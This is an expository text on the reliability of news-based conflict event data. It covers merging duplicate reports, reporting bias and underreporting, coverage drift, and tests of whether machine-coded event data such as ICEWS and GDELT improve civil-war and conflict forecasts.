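Merging reports also discards their disagreements. For *Lost in Aggregation*, Cook and Weidmann (2019) had nine reports of a protest in Osh, Kyrgyzstan, on 21 March 2005. One put the crowd at 200 and another at 3,000. One said the security forces were absent, and another said they had intervened physically. Merging them into a single record requires choosing between these accounts or averaging them. Cook and Weidmann reviewed 11 event datasets. Nine used several sources, but none of the nine explained in detail how it combined them.

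They recommend giving every report its own row, with a label showing which event it describes. Exact reprints should still be removed because they add no independent information. Researchers can then compare different rules for merging reports. The software package eventreport (van Baalen and Höglund, 2026) is designed for this comparison. Its guide plots weekly deaths from electoral violence in Côte d'Ivoire during the 2010–2011 crisis, first using the most commonly reported date and death toll for each event, then the latest reported date and highest toll. The weekly totals differ sharply. A forecaster could run a model on both versions to see whether an alert depends on the merging rule.

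Keeping individual reports can also improve statistical estimates. In Cook and Weidmann's simulations, a model that used all the reports did better than relying on one source or picking the most accurate report only half the time. Always picking the most accurate report did better still, but nobody can do that with real events. In their data on protests in autocracies, the model also showed that BBC reports put turnout about 22 percent lower than Associated Press reports did.

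When researchers use reported turnout to explain something else, such as whether a protest turns violent, errors in the reports make its effect look too small. Cook and Weidmann correct for this by adding noise to the turnout figures, measuring how much the estimated effect shrinks, and extrapolating back to estimate what it would be with no errors. The correction raised the estimated effect of turnout on violence by about 22 percent. It matters less for forecasting violence than for explaining it, because new reports will contain errors too. If those errors are of the usual size, forecasts should generally use the uncorrected estimate.

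Even when the reports are kept, someone still has to decide which ones describe the same event. Human coders did this for Cook and Weidmann's data. An automated system's matching errors would carry over into the analysis, but if the reports were saved, its operators could redo the matching when a better method became available.

### Measuring missed duplicates and wrong merges

An auditor can measure both kinds of error by choosing some cities and weeks, collecting all the records from them and from the days just before and after, and having two people sort the underlying reports into events. Drawing random pairs from the whole dataset would waste most of the effort, because hardly any would be duplicates. The auditor then compares the software's groups with the human ones:

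pair precision = correctly merged pairs ÷ all merged pairs

pair recall = correctly merged pairs ÷ all pairs about the same event

Low pair precision means the software has merged separate events, and low pair recall means it has missed duplicates. In the example of 4 May, the daily rule puts 36 records in one group and 4 in the other, which makes 636 merged pairs. In 376 of these, both records are about the same protest, so pair precision is 59 percent. There are 464 same-protest pairs in total, so pair recall is 81 percent.

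These measures give most weight to heavily covered events. The teachers' protest accounts for 435 of the 464 pairs and the residents' protest for only one, so a method could lose the residents' protest and still score well. The auditor should also count how many final records contain reports of only one event, and how many events have all their reports in one record. Under the daily rule, neither of the two records contains reports of only one protest, and one of the three protests has all its reports in one record.

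A better rule can make the total event count less accurate. Adding the protesters' group to the rule without correcting the dates raises the count from 2 to 5, further from the true figure of 3. But it raises pair precision to 100 percent and leaves pair recall unchanged, so the only remaining errors come from the wrong dates. The auditor should make these comparisons separately for quiet and busy weeks, because a rule that merges more separate protests as unrest spreads will hide the rise the system is supposed to detect.

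## Correcting for uneven and changing news coverage

Removing duplicates brings the data closer to one record for each event in the news. But reporters miss many events, get the details of others wrong, and cover more of what happens in some years than in others. Better coding software does little to fix these problems, because it can only work from what reporters wrote.

### Events that never reach the news

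Suppose newspapers report 40 of a country's 100 protests. Software that recognises 60 percent of the reported protests will record 24. Even perfect software would record only 40, because newspapers didn't report the other 60.

The missing events also differ from the reported ones. *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets* (Demarest and Langer, 2019) reviews research showing that protests get more coverage when they are large or violent, involve prominent people, or have professional publicists. Several studies it cites found that conservative newspapers play down violent demonstrations to avoid encouraging imitators. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries. Rebels often fight in rural areas far from the capital, where communications are poor and danger keeps reporters away.

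International news agencies are more selective than national papers, which are more selective than local ones. In an earlier comparison of datasets on Nigeria, Demarest and Langer found that international sources underreported conflict events, especially protests. In both Nigeria and Pakistan, the choice of sources also affected which parts of the country seemed to have the most conflict. Local papers can fill some of the gaps, although their owners or the government may control what they print.

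Low coverage distorts event counts most when there are few events to report. Suppose three protests take place in a province where reporters cover each protest independently with a one-in-five chance. The chance that none reaches the news is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent. If reporters cover four in five, it is under 1 percent. A forecasting model can adjust for a province's consistently low counts by comparing each month with that province's own past, but it still can't distinguish a month with no protests from a month with three unreported ones.

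### Errors in the news reports

In *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2014) checked the details in news reports against military records from Afghanistan. The records came from SIGACTS, a database of incidents that US and Coalition forces compiled for their own use. He compared them with a preliminary version of UCDP's Afghan data that drew only on international news. He matched 1,077 deadly incidents between the Taliban and Coalition forces in 2008 and 2009, according to his article for Good Authority, a political science site.

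Only about half of the news-based locations were within 15 km of the locations that soldiers had recorded by GPS. The errors were larger away from densely populated areas, and smaller for roadside bombs than for shootings. Weidmann thinks the number of witnesses explains both patterns, since people can look at the site of an explosion more safely than they can watch a gunfight. Some of the error may come from UCDP's coders rather than the reporters, because a coder who knows only the district has to choose a point within it.

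The two sources gave the same casualty count in about half of the cases, and the news figures were not consistently too high or too low. A monthly total should therefore be more reliable than the toll from a single attack. Similarly, many location errors of 15 km are acceptable in a forecast for a whole province, but not in one for individual villages.

This comparison covers only incidents that reached the news, so it can't show how many deaths the news missed, and UCDP's totals may still be too low. Vesco and colleagues have published software that converts a death toll recorded by UCDP into a range of plausible tolls. They consider this range more realistic than UCDP's own low and high estimates.

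### Whether phones increase violence or reports of it

In 2013, Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach reported that African areas with mobile phone coverage had more political violence. Phones may help armed groups organise, but they also help witnesses reach reporters, which may make violence in those areas more likely to be recorded. Dafoe (2015) warned that this kind of measurement bias could account for the result.

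Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, returned to the Afghan military records, which contain almost all insurgent attacks, and identified the attacks that international news had reported. Attacks in areas with phone coverage were more likely to be reported. Phone coverage seemed to increase violence when he used only the reported attacks, but it had no effect when he used the military records.

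He also devised a test for countries without such records. Reporters will probably cover an attack that kills 20 people whether or not the area has phone coverage. So if reporting bias is creating the link between phone coverage and violence, the link should be weaker for deadlier attacks. It was weaker in the African data, which Weidmann took as a sign that reporting bias explained much of the 2013 result.

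Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied in *A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data* (2017). In a supplementary appendix, they show that the outcome of Weidmann's test depends on which of UCDP's death estimates is used to rank the attacks. When they used the high estimate and broke ties at random, the link weakened among deadlier attacks, but it did not when they used the best estimate. Ties are a serious problem because 325 of the attacks in 2008 had a best estimate of at most one death.

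They then tested how many unreported attacks it would take to overturn their finding. They added invented attacks to areas without phone coverage, either in places where violence was likely given their other characteristics or in places chosen at random. They then estimated the effect of phones again, repeating this 1,000 times for each level of underreporting. The results below come from models that follow the same places over three years.

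| Share of attacks recorded in areas without phones | Estimates still positive, attacks added where likely | Estimates still positive, attacks added at random |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 85% | 97% | 89% |
| 80% | 93% | 79% |
| 75% | 86% | 66% |

The estimate stayed positive in nearly every run of the models that compared different places at one time. Hollenbach and Pierskalla conclude that reporting bias seriously threatens their finding only if reporting in Africa was as patchy as in Afghanistan, and then only in some of their models.

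The table somewhat overstates how robust the finding is, because a positive estimate can still be too small to distinguish from zero. The test also covers a limited range of underreporting. Hollenbach and Pierskalla assume that phone coverage adds seven percentage points to the share of attacks reported, in line with the Afghan results. If reporters cover 50 percent of attacks in areas without phone coverage and would cover 57 percent with it, the data for those areas contain 50 ÷ 57, or 88 percent, of the attacks they would contain with coverage. If the figures are 14 and 21 percent, the data contain only 67 percent, which is more severe underreporting than anything in the table. It is hard to say which case is closer to the truth without records for Africa comparable to the Afghan military records.

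Another study, *Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence*, examined how precisely reports dated events in Africa from 2008 to 2010. Access to communications improved that precision only very slightly. This is reassuring about the details of reported events, but the study doesn't measure how many events went unreported.

The true effect of phones on violence is unsettled even in Afghanistan. *Mobile Phone Access and Insurgent Violence* (Gonzalez, 2022) used military records from 2012 and a model of radio signals to compare one-kilometre squares just inside phone coverage with squares just outside it. About 4 percent of the squares just outside had an attack, about 2 percentage points more than just inside. Gonzalez suggests that phones let civilians inform on insurgents more safely. But Gonzalez chose the exact signal cutoff partly because the graphs showed a clear drop in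 attacks there, which makes a chance result more likely.

If Gonzalez is right, news-based data could show a trend in the wrong direction. Suppose a new phone mast reduces attacks in a district from 100 a month to 90, while the share that reporters cover rises from 30 to 37 percent. Recorded attacks would rise from 30 to 33, so the data fed into a forecasting model would show a slight escalation even though the district had become safer.

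### Estimating what two sources both missed

When no military database is available, the overlap between two news sources gives some idea of how much both have missed. *Two Wrongs Make a Right* (Cook, Blas and colleagues, 2017) compares this to counting fish in a pond. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. The smaller the share of marked fish in a second catch, the more fish probably remain uncaught.

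Their model applies this to whether an event, such as government repression, occurred in a given country and month:

probability that neither source reports an event = (1 − *F*) + *F* × *a*₁ × *a*₂

Here *F* is the probability that an event occurred, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the probabilities that each source missed an event that did occur. The first term covers months with no event, and the second covers months with an event that both sources missed. An ordinary model treats both kinds of month as peaceful.

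Suppose the probability of repression in a given month is 30 percent, and the two sources miss 70 and 50 percent of the months with repression. The probability of no report is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.805. Unreported repression accounts for 0.105 of this, so a month with no reports still has a 13 percent chance of having included repression. If the two sources miss only 20 and 10 percent, the chance is less than 1 percent. A month without reports is therefore much better evidence of calm in a well-covered country than in a poorly covered one.

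*The Prevalence and Severity of Underreporting Bias in Machine- and Human-Coded Data* (Bagozzi, Brandt and colleagues, 2018) applied the model to repression in Africa in 2012 and 2013. It compared ICEWS with the human-coded Social Conflict in Africa Database (SCAD), using only records from the Associated Press (AP) and Agence France-Presse (AFP). The counts, from the paper's supplemental appendix, are of months in which a country had at least one report of repression.

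| Reported by | SCAD (human-coded) | ICEWS (machine-coded) |
|---|---|---|
| AP only | 23 | 43 |
| AFP only | 55 | 219 |
| Both agencies | 21 | 106 |
| All months with a report | 99 | 368 |

In SCAD, AP missed 55 of the 76 months with repression that AFP reported, and AFP missed 23 of the 44 that AP reported. If each agency missed months independently of the other, both would have missed 38 percent of all months with repression (55 ÷ 76 × 23 ÷ 44). The same calculation for ICEWS gives 19 percent. These are rough figures. Cook and colleagues made a similar calculation for individual acts of repression in SCAD and estimated that only 14 percent went unreported.

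The share that an agency misses also varies from country to country. Cook and colleagues account for this by including the number of stories each agency published about a country on subjects other than conflict. Agencies missed less repression in countries where they published more of these stories. Before making this correction, Cook and colleagues found no clear link between wealth and repression in African countries, because heavier coverage of richer countries obscured it. After the correction, they found less repression in richer countries.

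Bagozzi and colleagues found much the same pattern in ICEWS and concluded that machine-coded data are as valid as human-coded data. As a check, they compared the corrected predictions with independent scores for human rights protection. The correlations were −0.593 for SCAD and −0.590 for ICEWS, meaning that predicted repression tended to be higher where protection was worse.

This check is less demanding than it sounds, because both sets of predictions depend only on a country's income, population and level of democracy. They can agree even if the two datasets record repression in different months, as the datasets often did. ICEWS found repression in 325 months from AFP stories, but SCAD's human coders, also using AFP, recorded it in only 54 of those months. ICEWS's finer categories of repression may explain some of the gap, but some of the extra months are probably coding errors. The result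 supports using machine-coded data to study which countries are repressive, but it is much weaker support for using them to predict when repression will get worse.

Coding errors also break the model's assumption that every reported event is real. Bagozzi and colleagues met this problem when studying rebel and paramilitary violence against civilians in Colombia from 2000 to 2009, using reports from Reuters and the Spanish agency EFE. ICEWS had at least one report for 308 combinations of municipality and year, but only 37 had reports from both agencies. In UCDP's human-coded data, 18 out of 224 had reports from both. These small overlaps suggest that both agencies missed a great deal. But most of the cases that ICEWS recorded from either agency, and most that UCDP recorded from EFE, had no such violence in CINEP's more detailed records. Some of these were probably real attacks assigned to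 the wrong municipality, which count as a false report in one place and a missed attack in another.

The model also becomes imprecise when both sources miss the vast majority of events. In simulations where the sources missed 85 and 90 percent of events and the true effect was 1, the average estimate from an ordinary model was off by about 0.47. The average estimate from the simplest version of Cook and colleagues' model was off by about 0.12, but its estimates varied so much that a single one could easily be off by 0.5. Bagozzi and colleagues' appendix corrects an error in the model's published formula.

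### Violence that someone wants to hide

The overlap method also assumes that the two sources miss events independently. That assumption fails when a government or an armed group keeps everyone out of an area. Suppose soldiers kill civilians in 100 incidents and seal off the area around 50 of them. Two outlets each report 40 of the other 50, including 32 that both report. The usual estimate of the total is 40 × 40 ÷ 32, or 50. Since the outlets together reported 48 incidents, the estimate implies that they missed 2, when they actually missed 52.

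Replacing one of the outlets with a human rights organisation may not solve this. In *Strategic Reporting*, Gibilisco and Steinberg model a government that decides whether to admit to killing civilians, knowing that a non-governmental organisation (NGO) may investigate. In their model, underreporting by the government and underreporting by the NGO tend to rise together. The government also hides more than the NGO misses when investigations are hard to carry out, so comparing their reports is least reassuring where investigators struggle to work.

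Gibilisco and Steinberg add that a government has more reason to hide killings that would greatly reduce its public support. The killings most likely to provoke unrest may therefore be the least likely to appear in official figures, which would make those figures less useful for early warning.

Other events are missing because the press did not report them. *An agenda for addressing bias in conflict data* (Miller, Kishi and colleagues, 2022) gives Eritrea and North Korea as examples of states that suppress journalism, and notes that partisan outlets may leave out violence by their own side. Armed groups can also silence witnesses. In Gonzalez's model, insurgents punish civilians who inform the government, and the same threat could stop people from talking to reporters. A group's own propaganda may still be evidence that an attack took place, even if its details are unreliable.

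If stories about football, weather and markets in a province suddenly disappear at the same time as stories about protests, reporters have probably lost access. The operators should then treat the province's protest count as missing, not as zero.

### When coverage grows or shrinks

If reporters always covered 30 percent of events, a model could still follow the trend. Measurement drift, a change in the share of events recorded, is harder to handle because it looks like a change in the violence. Suppose a country has 100 violent events every month, and the dataset adds sources that raise the share it records from 30 to 45 percent. Recorded events rise by half, although the violence has not changed.

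Many analysts try to correct for uneven and changing news coverage by dividing the number of recorded events by the total number of news stories. The invented figures below show when this works.

| Situation | Real events | Recorded events | All news stories | Recorded events per 1,000 stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month | 100 | 30 | 10,000 | 3.0 |
| Coverage grows equally everywhere | 100 | 45 | 15,000 | 3.0 |
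| A war elsewhere adds stories | 100 | 30 | 15,000 | 2.0 |
| New outlets cover only this country | 100 | 45 | 10,200 | 4.4 |

Dividing a country's count of violent events by the total number of events for all countries fully corrects for growing coverage when coverage of that country grows at the same rate as all news. If a war elsewhere raises the total by half, a country with steady violence will appear a third less violent even though nothing there has changed. If new outlets cover only that country, its count rises without any rise in violence, and dividing by the total removes almost none of the increase.

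Dividing by the number of stories about the same country avoids the problem of wars elsewhere, but it can hide a crisis. Suppose 30 of 600 stories about a country report separate protests. Protests then double, and so does all coverage of the country, as papers add interviews and commentary. Now 60 of 1,200 stories report protests, and the rate is still 5 percent. Dividing only by stories that are not about conflict, as Cook and colleagues did, would reduce this problem. However, if reporters drop other subjects to cover the crisis, the rate will rise faster than the protests. Giving the forecasting model both the event count and the number of non-conflict stories is safer than dividing one by the other in advance.

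When reporters' interests change, coverage of one type of event can change more than coverage of others. Miller and colleagues point out that conflict-related sexual violence now gets more attention as a deliberate tactic of war, so records of it may increase even if the violence does not. Adjusting for total news volume would not correct for this.

### Practical checks

Analysts can detect drift by keeping a separate count of events from a fixed panel of outlets that have published throughout the period. If the full count rises from 40 to 60 while the panel's count rises from 20 to 21, new sources probably explain most of the increase. Miller and colleagues, two of whom were at ACLED, warn that a fixed list misses events and that the outlets on it may change their coverage. Fighting may also close some outlets, so the panel can shrink just as violence grows. The panel is therefore better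 used to check a trend than to replace the full data.

Operators also need a log of every change to their sources. ACLED publishes one. It reports that ACLED lost a partner's data on Somalia in September 2024, and that a new local network then increased the number of weekly events recorded there by about 50 percent from June 2025, which is as large as the false rise in the example above. In Nigeria, ACLED lost a source of about 20 percent of its events in March 2025 because of US aid cuts. A year later, it published replacement data for March to September 2025. A forecaster who used the live data in 2025 would have seen a drop in violence that no longer appears in the dataset.

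Even a good log should be checked against the data. According to one ACLED entry for Haiti, three new sources have added about 5 percent to event counts since January 2025, and earlier data from them are not available. Another entry, apparently for the same sources, lists data going back to January 2018. If the first entry is right, the counts have a small artificial step at the start of 2025, but if the second is right, correcting for that step would introduce an error. Counting the events from these sources in each year should show which entry is correct.

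A source that does not depend on the news, perhaps police or hospital records or a local monitoring group's list, can show whether reporting has changed. Suppose a group lists 80 attacks each year, and the news-based dataset contains 24 of them in the first year and 36 in the second. The share captured has risen from 30 to 45 percent, enough to explain a 50 percent rise in the dataset's count of attacks. But with only 80 attacks a year, the increase of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. The operators would need a longer list to correct the dataset confidently.

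Finally, operators should report a system's results separately for poorly covered places. They could group provinces by the number of ordinary news stories about them and calculate precision and recall for each group. These results can still overstate accuracy if the outcome data also come from the news, because a forecast of calm is scored as correct when violence goes unreported. If a province gets hardly any coverage, labeling it "not enough coverage" on the risk map would be more honest than showing a low risk of conflict.

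## Testing whether event data improve conflict forecasts

After checking the records, removing duplicates and adjusting for coverage, forecasters still need to test whether event data improve their forecasts. They can do this by adding machine-coded records of protests, threats and clashes to a model that already includes past violence and basic facts about each country, then comparing its forecasts with and without those records. The figures for past violence usually come from UCDP's human-coded data.

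### How data errors weaken a forecast

Suppose each extra protest in a province raises the next month's risk of violence by 2 percentage points. Real protest counts have a variance of 4, and random coding errors add another 4. A model trained on the recorded counts will underestimate the effect of a protest:

estimated effect = true effect × signal variance ÷ (signal variance + error variance)

Here the effect shrinks by half, to 1 percentage point, and the counts explain half as much of the variation in violence. As with Cook and Weidmann's turnout figures, correcting the estimate would not improve the forecast, because the model distinguishes dangerous months from ordinary ones less well.

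The loss is greater when the model also includes a variable correlated with protests. If recent deaths have a correlation of 0.7 with real protests, and the death figures are accurate, the estimated effect of protests falls to about a third of its true size because the model attributes part of it to the deaths. So when event data add little to a model based on past violence, the data may be too noisy or protests may add no further information, and the model's score is the same either way.

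Counting events over longer periods reduces random error but delays the warning. If the real level of protest stays the same for a month, adding up four weeks multiplies the signal variance by 16 but the error variance by only 4, so the estimated effect rises from 50 percent of the true effect to 80 percent. Errors that repeat every week, such as placing provincial protests in the capital, do not average out.

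Reporting bias does less harm when it stays constant over time. If reporters consistently cover 20 percent of protests in one country and 80 percent in another, the model can use the logarithm of each count and estimate a separate constant for each country. These constants account for the difference in coverage, at least where counts are rarely zero, so the model compares each country with its own past.

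Constants cannot correct for drift, because they stay fixed while coverage changes. Chiba and Gleditsch (2017), in *The shape of things to come*, found that ICEWS's monthly counts of domestic events rose steadily from 1996, for cooperation as well as conflict, although most scholars thought violent conflict had declined. They let the weight of an event change over time, and models without a time trend fitted the data noticeably worse. But this correction assumes drift follows a straight line. If the weight on fighting starts at 0.10 and falls by 0.001 a month, it reaches zero after 100 months and then turns negative, so more fighting lowers the predicted risk of conflict.

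Drift also differs between datasets. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) checked several of them against 2,038 documented events between countries from 1995 to 2018. The share that ICEWS detected fell by about 4.5 percentage points per decade, even though ICEWS was recording more events. The share detected by Phoenix, an open-source dataset, fell by about 9 points per decade, while GDELT's share hardly changed.

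GDELT's consistency is less useful than it appears. It recorded an event in the expected direction for 97.2 percent of the documented events, but a documented conflict was associated with a yearly Goldstein score only 0.12 points lower, compared with 0.48 points lower in ICEWS and 1.47 in the study's own database. GDELT probably contains so many other records that a real conflict barely changes the average.

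### Predicting news coverage instead of violence

A model can also score well without forecasting conflict well. *Forecasting Geopolitical Events with a Sparse Temporal Fusion Transformer and Gaussian Process* (2025) used weekly GDELT counts by event type for 97 provinces in Iraq, Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and Israel to train and evaluate a model. The median nonzero count was 3, but the top 1 percent of nonzero counts exceeded 120. A count of 120 could mean 120 clashes or one clash with 120 reports. If coverage stays high for weeks after a major attack, a model can score well by predicting the coverage.

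Taking the outcome from ACLED or UCDP only partly solves this problem, because both rely heavily on the news. A stronger check uses an outcome recorded independently of the news. Mueller and Rauh (2017), in *Reading Between the Lines*, forecast conflict from the topics of newspaper stories, then tested whether the same topics could predict large refugee flows, which are measured from registers, surveys and censuses. The AUC was 0.76 to 0.78, about the same as for the onset of armed conflict. This is good evidence that the news contained information about events on the ground as well as about future news.

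### The 80 percent claimed for ICEWS

Lockheed Martin said its ICEWS models had "an aggregate forecast accuracy of more than 80 percent". A 2010 article by Sean O'Brien of DARPA presented the results of the project's first two phases, according to *ICEWS Publications*, a list of ICEWS papers.

The 80 percent figure means little without the base rate, because when crises are rare, a model that never predicts one is also highly accurate. ICEWS combined several kinds of model and more than 100 data sources, so even an excellent score would not show how much the event data contributed.

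The Political Instability Task Force got a similar figure with much simpler models. Slides from Parus Analytics, Schrodt's consultancy, put the task force's two-year forecasts at roughly 80 percent, mostly from logistic models with a small standard set of variables. That figure is an AUC, so it does not mean that 80 percent of the forecasts were right, and these numbers do not show which of the two systems is better.

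*WIRED*'s well-known 2011 criticism of ICEWS for missing the Arab Spring was also unfair. The project covered only Asia at the time, as Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation* (2013) points out.

### What ICEWS added to forecasts of civil war

Chiba and Gleditsch tested whether event data improve conflict forecasts by adding them to a model of long-term risk that included population, income, democracy and inequality between ethnic groups. They used monthly ICEWS counts of events between governments and dissidents, and counted acts by the government separately from acts against it. They took the start and end dates of conflicts from UCDP, and separated conflicts over territory from conflicts over who governs.

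The researchers tested the models in two ways. In cross-validation, they split the country-months at random into four parts, trained the models on three and forecast the fourth. They also trained the models on data up to 2012 and forecast 2013 and 2014. The figures are areas under the ROC curve (AUCs).

| Onset forecast | Long-term risk only | Long-term risk and events | Events only |
|---|---|---|---|
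| Territorial, cross-validation | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.693 |
| Governmental, cross-validation | 0.819 | 0.863 | 0.660 |
| Territorial, 2013–14 | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.636 |
| Governmental, 2013–14 | 0.884 | 0.868 | 0.592 |

Event data improved forecasts of governmental conflicts in cross-validation but made them slightly worse in 2013–14. For territorial conflicts, event data improved forecasts only in 2013–14. Chiba and Gleditsch call the improvement modest and not entirely consistent, which seems right.

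The random split may have made the event data look more useful than they are. It allows a model to train on months before and after the one it forecasts, so the test months never contain a level of news coverage that is new to the model. The differences could also be due to chance. With only five onsets, each accounts for a fifth of the AUC. Moving one from the top of the ranking to the middle lowers the AUC by 0.10, which is more than event data changed any score in the table.

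The number of extra onsets identified was also small. At a threshold of 1 percent, the model of long-term risk identified 41 of the 74 territorial onsets from 1996 to 2012 (55.4 percent), and adding hostile physical acts raised this to 43 (58.1 percent). These onsets were in the training data, so identifying them was easier than forecasting new ones.

Event data alone did much worse. In 2005, the events-only model gave Australia a relatively high risk of civil war because of the Cronulla riots, in which surfers clashed with young people of Middle Eastern origin at a beach near Sydney. The riots were real, so better coding would not have removed the false signal. The long-term variables helped because Australia had few of the conditions that lead to civil war.

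Chiba and Gleditsch also tried adding up Goldstein scores instead of counting events, but found little evidence that this worked better. A month with ten attacks and ten peace meetings can have a total score near zero, like a month in which nothing happened.

### The dispute over smoothed accuracy curves

Blair and Sambanis (2020), in *Forecasting Civil Wars*, were more optimistic about event data. ICEWS has over 300 event categories, and they thought collapsing these into broad classes such as material conflict, as Chiba and Gleditsch had done, discarded too much information. They chose specific events that are important in theories of escalation. Their model forecast civil war onset better than models with event selections based less on theory, and better than models based on countries' long-term characteristics. They concluded that event data can replace the long-term variables in short-range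 forecasts.

Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, reported several mistakes in that analysis. They also found that the main result depended on smoothing the ROC curves (the AUC is the area under a ROC curve). Without smoothing, several of the less theoretical models did better.

An ROC curve plots the share of onsets a model catches against the share of quiet cases it wrongly flags, as the alert threshold falls. When there are few onsets, the curve rises in large steps. Parametric smoothing replaces the steps with a curve of an assumed shape, such as the shape that results when the forecasts for onsets and for quiet cases each follow a bell curve. The invented forecasts below show how smoothing can change which model scores higher.

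| | Forecasts for three quiet countries | Forecasts for four countries with an onset | AUC without smoothing | AUC with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20%, 30%, 40% | 10%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 20%, 30%, 40% | 33%, 34%, 36%, 37% | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Model A ranks three onsets above every quiet country and badly misses the fourth. That one miss makes the bell curve fitted to its onset forecasts very wide, so the curve overlaps heavily with the one for the quiet countries. Smoothing therefore lowers model A's score and puts model B ahead, although model A ordered more of the pairs correctly.

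In their reply, *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction*, Blair and Sambanis (2021) call smoothing a minor technical question and the choice of unsmoothed curves subjective. They report that their model did as well as or better than the alternatives on a range of other measures. In 2020 they had made the stronger claim that it outperformed the alternatives.

Unsmoothed curves seem the safer choice because they show how the model ranked the actual cases without assuming a shape for the curve. But if smoothing can reverse the order of the models, the differences between them were probably too small to establish with so few civil wars. The dispute is mainly about how to choose events for a model, so it doesn't settle how much any set of events adds to a model that already includes past violence and long-term risk.

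### Later tests of GDELT and ICEWS

A test of GDELT came from a forecasting competition run by the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), a research project based at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Competitors forecast changes in each African country's deaths from conflicts involving a state, two to seven months ahead. The competition measured these as changes in the logarithm of one plus UCDP's monthly death count, so a rise from 9 deaths to 99 counted the same as a rise from 99 to 999.

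Attinà, Carammia and Iacus (2022), in *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net*, fitted a separate model for each country, using a method that drops variables that do not help the forecast. They used 653 variables from ViEWS, which already included UCDP and ACLED data, and added 100 from GDELT. The GDELT variables were counts for CAMEO's 20 main categories, each in five versions, such as the number of media mentions or the number of events weighted by Goldstein score.

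They then removed GDELT and compared the forecast errors for 2017 to 2019. On average, the forecasts were slightly better without GDELT, at every horizon and on all three measures of error. Forecasts got worse only for Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Niger, and improved most for Libya, Mali, Mozambique and Chad.

With so many countries in the test, GDELT would probably seem to improve the forecasts for a few by chance. A forecaster would need to see it help in the same three countries in a later period before using it for them. The test may also have somewhat understated GDELT's value, because some of the weights treated material cooperation as more hostile than verbal cooperation. A reviewer pointed out this flaw after the competition had begun.

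Attinà and colleagues argue that GDELT is still worth including because it helps explain the forecasts. For Cameroon, for example, the model selected the variables for threats and shows of force in 2015 and early 2016. But the forecasts for Cameroon were slightly better without GDELT, which makes it doubtful that those variables reflected what was driving the conflict.

*Catching the trigger* (Herlé, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested forecasts of the start of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Herlé added 268 monthly ICEWS event counts to 11 long-term variables, using disputes that began between 1995 and 2014, and concluded that the counts did not improve the forecasts. The full results are more mixed when both models being compared are random forests, which combine many decision trees.

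| Onset of interstate disputes, random forest | Long-term variables | With ICEWS counts |
|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.254 | 0.114 |
| Average precision | 0.233 | 0.241 |
| AUC | 0.678 | 0.748 |

F2 resembles F1 but gives more weight to recall. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each rank where a real onset appears. In the earlier example of ten provinces, the onsets ranked first, third and sixth, so average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/6) ÷ 3, or 0.72. A random ranking has an average precision close to the base rate.

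F2 depends on the threshold at which a forecast becomes an alert, while the other two measures depend only on the ranking. The ICEWS counts improved the ranking, particularly on AUC, but at the chosen threshold the model did much worse at flagging onsets. A lower threshold might have changed the result. Herlé's other two tests support event data less, since average precision for predicting whether a dispute was under way fell from 0.993 to 0.988, and the F1 score for predicting its level of escalation fell from 0.90 to 0.85.

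The test set also made warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice. Herlé had removed most of the peaceful months, which left about 11 months without an onset for each month with one, while the real ratio was 5,010 to one. In the test, about half of the onset warnings from the other type of model were correct. At the real ratio, that model would give about 470 false warnings for every correct one, if it raised false warnings as often in the removed months as in the rest.

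### Forecasting from news text without event codes

Poor results from event data could mean that the news contains little warning of conflict, or that event coding discards the useful parts. Mueller and Rauh's comparison supports the second explanation. They used a topic model, which groups words that often appear together, to sort the content of 700,000 newspaper articles into 15 topics. They then used each topic's share of a country's news to forecast whether conflict would begin there the following year.

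They repeated this for every year from 1996, training only on earlier years. They reported two scores, both measured as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The overall score partly reflects how well a model distinguishes conflict-prone countries from others. The timing score removes each country's average risk and measures how well the model predicts when the risk rises. Armed conflict means at least 25 battle deaths in a year, and civil war at least 1,000.

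| Onset in the following year | ICEWS event counts | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| Civil war, overall | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Civil war, timing | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Armed conflict, overall | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Armed conflict, timing | 0.55 | 0.81 |

Topics and event counts have almost equal overall scores for civil war, but the event counts were poor at predicting timing, and for armed conflict they were little better than guessing. Timing matters most for early warning because people already know which countries are usually at risk. Topics may do better because they also reflect changes in ordinary news. In Mueller and Rauh's analysis, the disappearance of peaceful topics was a warning sign, which a dataset of protests and attacks would miss.

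The comparison is limited because adding up ICEWS events over a whole year hides any surge in its last few weeks, and the model had far fewer years of ICEWS data to learn from. The two models also used different news sources, so part of the gap may come from the articles rather than the coding.

Topics also improved forecasts that already accounted for earlier violence. Many civil wars grow out of smaller conflicts, so Mueller and Rauh built a model that used only each country's average risk and whether it already had an armed conflict. Adding topics raised the timing score for civil war from 0.81 to 0.90. At most levels of recall, precision doubled from about 10 percent to about 20 percent.

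More recent work uses the text in greater detail. In *From newswire to nexus*, Croicu and von der Maase (2025) studied 25 pairs of warring parties, such as a government and a rebel group. They condensed each month's articles about a pair into a long digest and trained language models to forecast whether the fighting would escalate, level off, de-escalate or stop. They trained on articles up to the end of 2021 and tested on the next 15 months. They still relied on human coding, because UCDP's records supplied the outcomes and helped the software link articles to the right pair.

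The baseline forecast drew at random from what had happened to each pair over 12 earlier months. One month ahead, two versions of a small language model scored almost twice as high as the baseline on average precision and F1. They were still clearly ahead at three months but had lost nearly all their advantage at six. A much larger model did worse than the baseline throughout.

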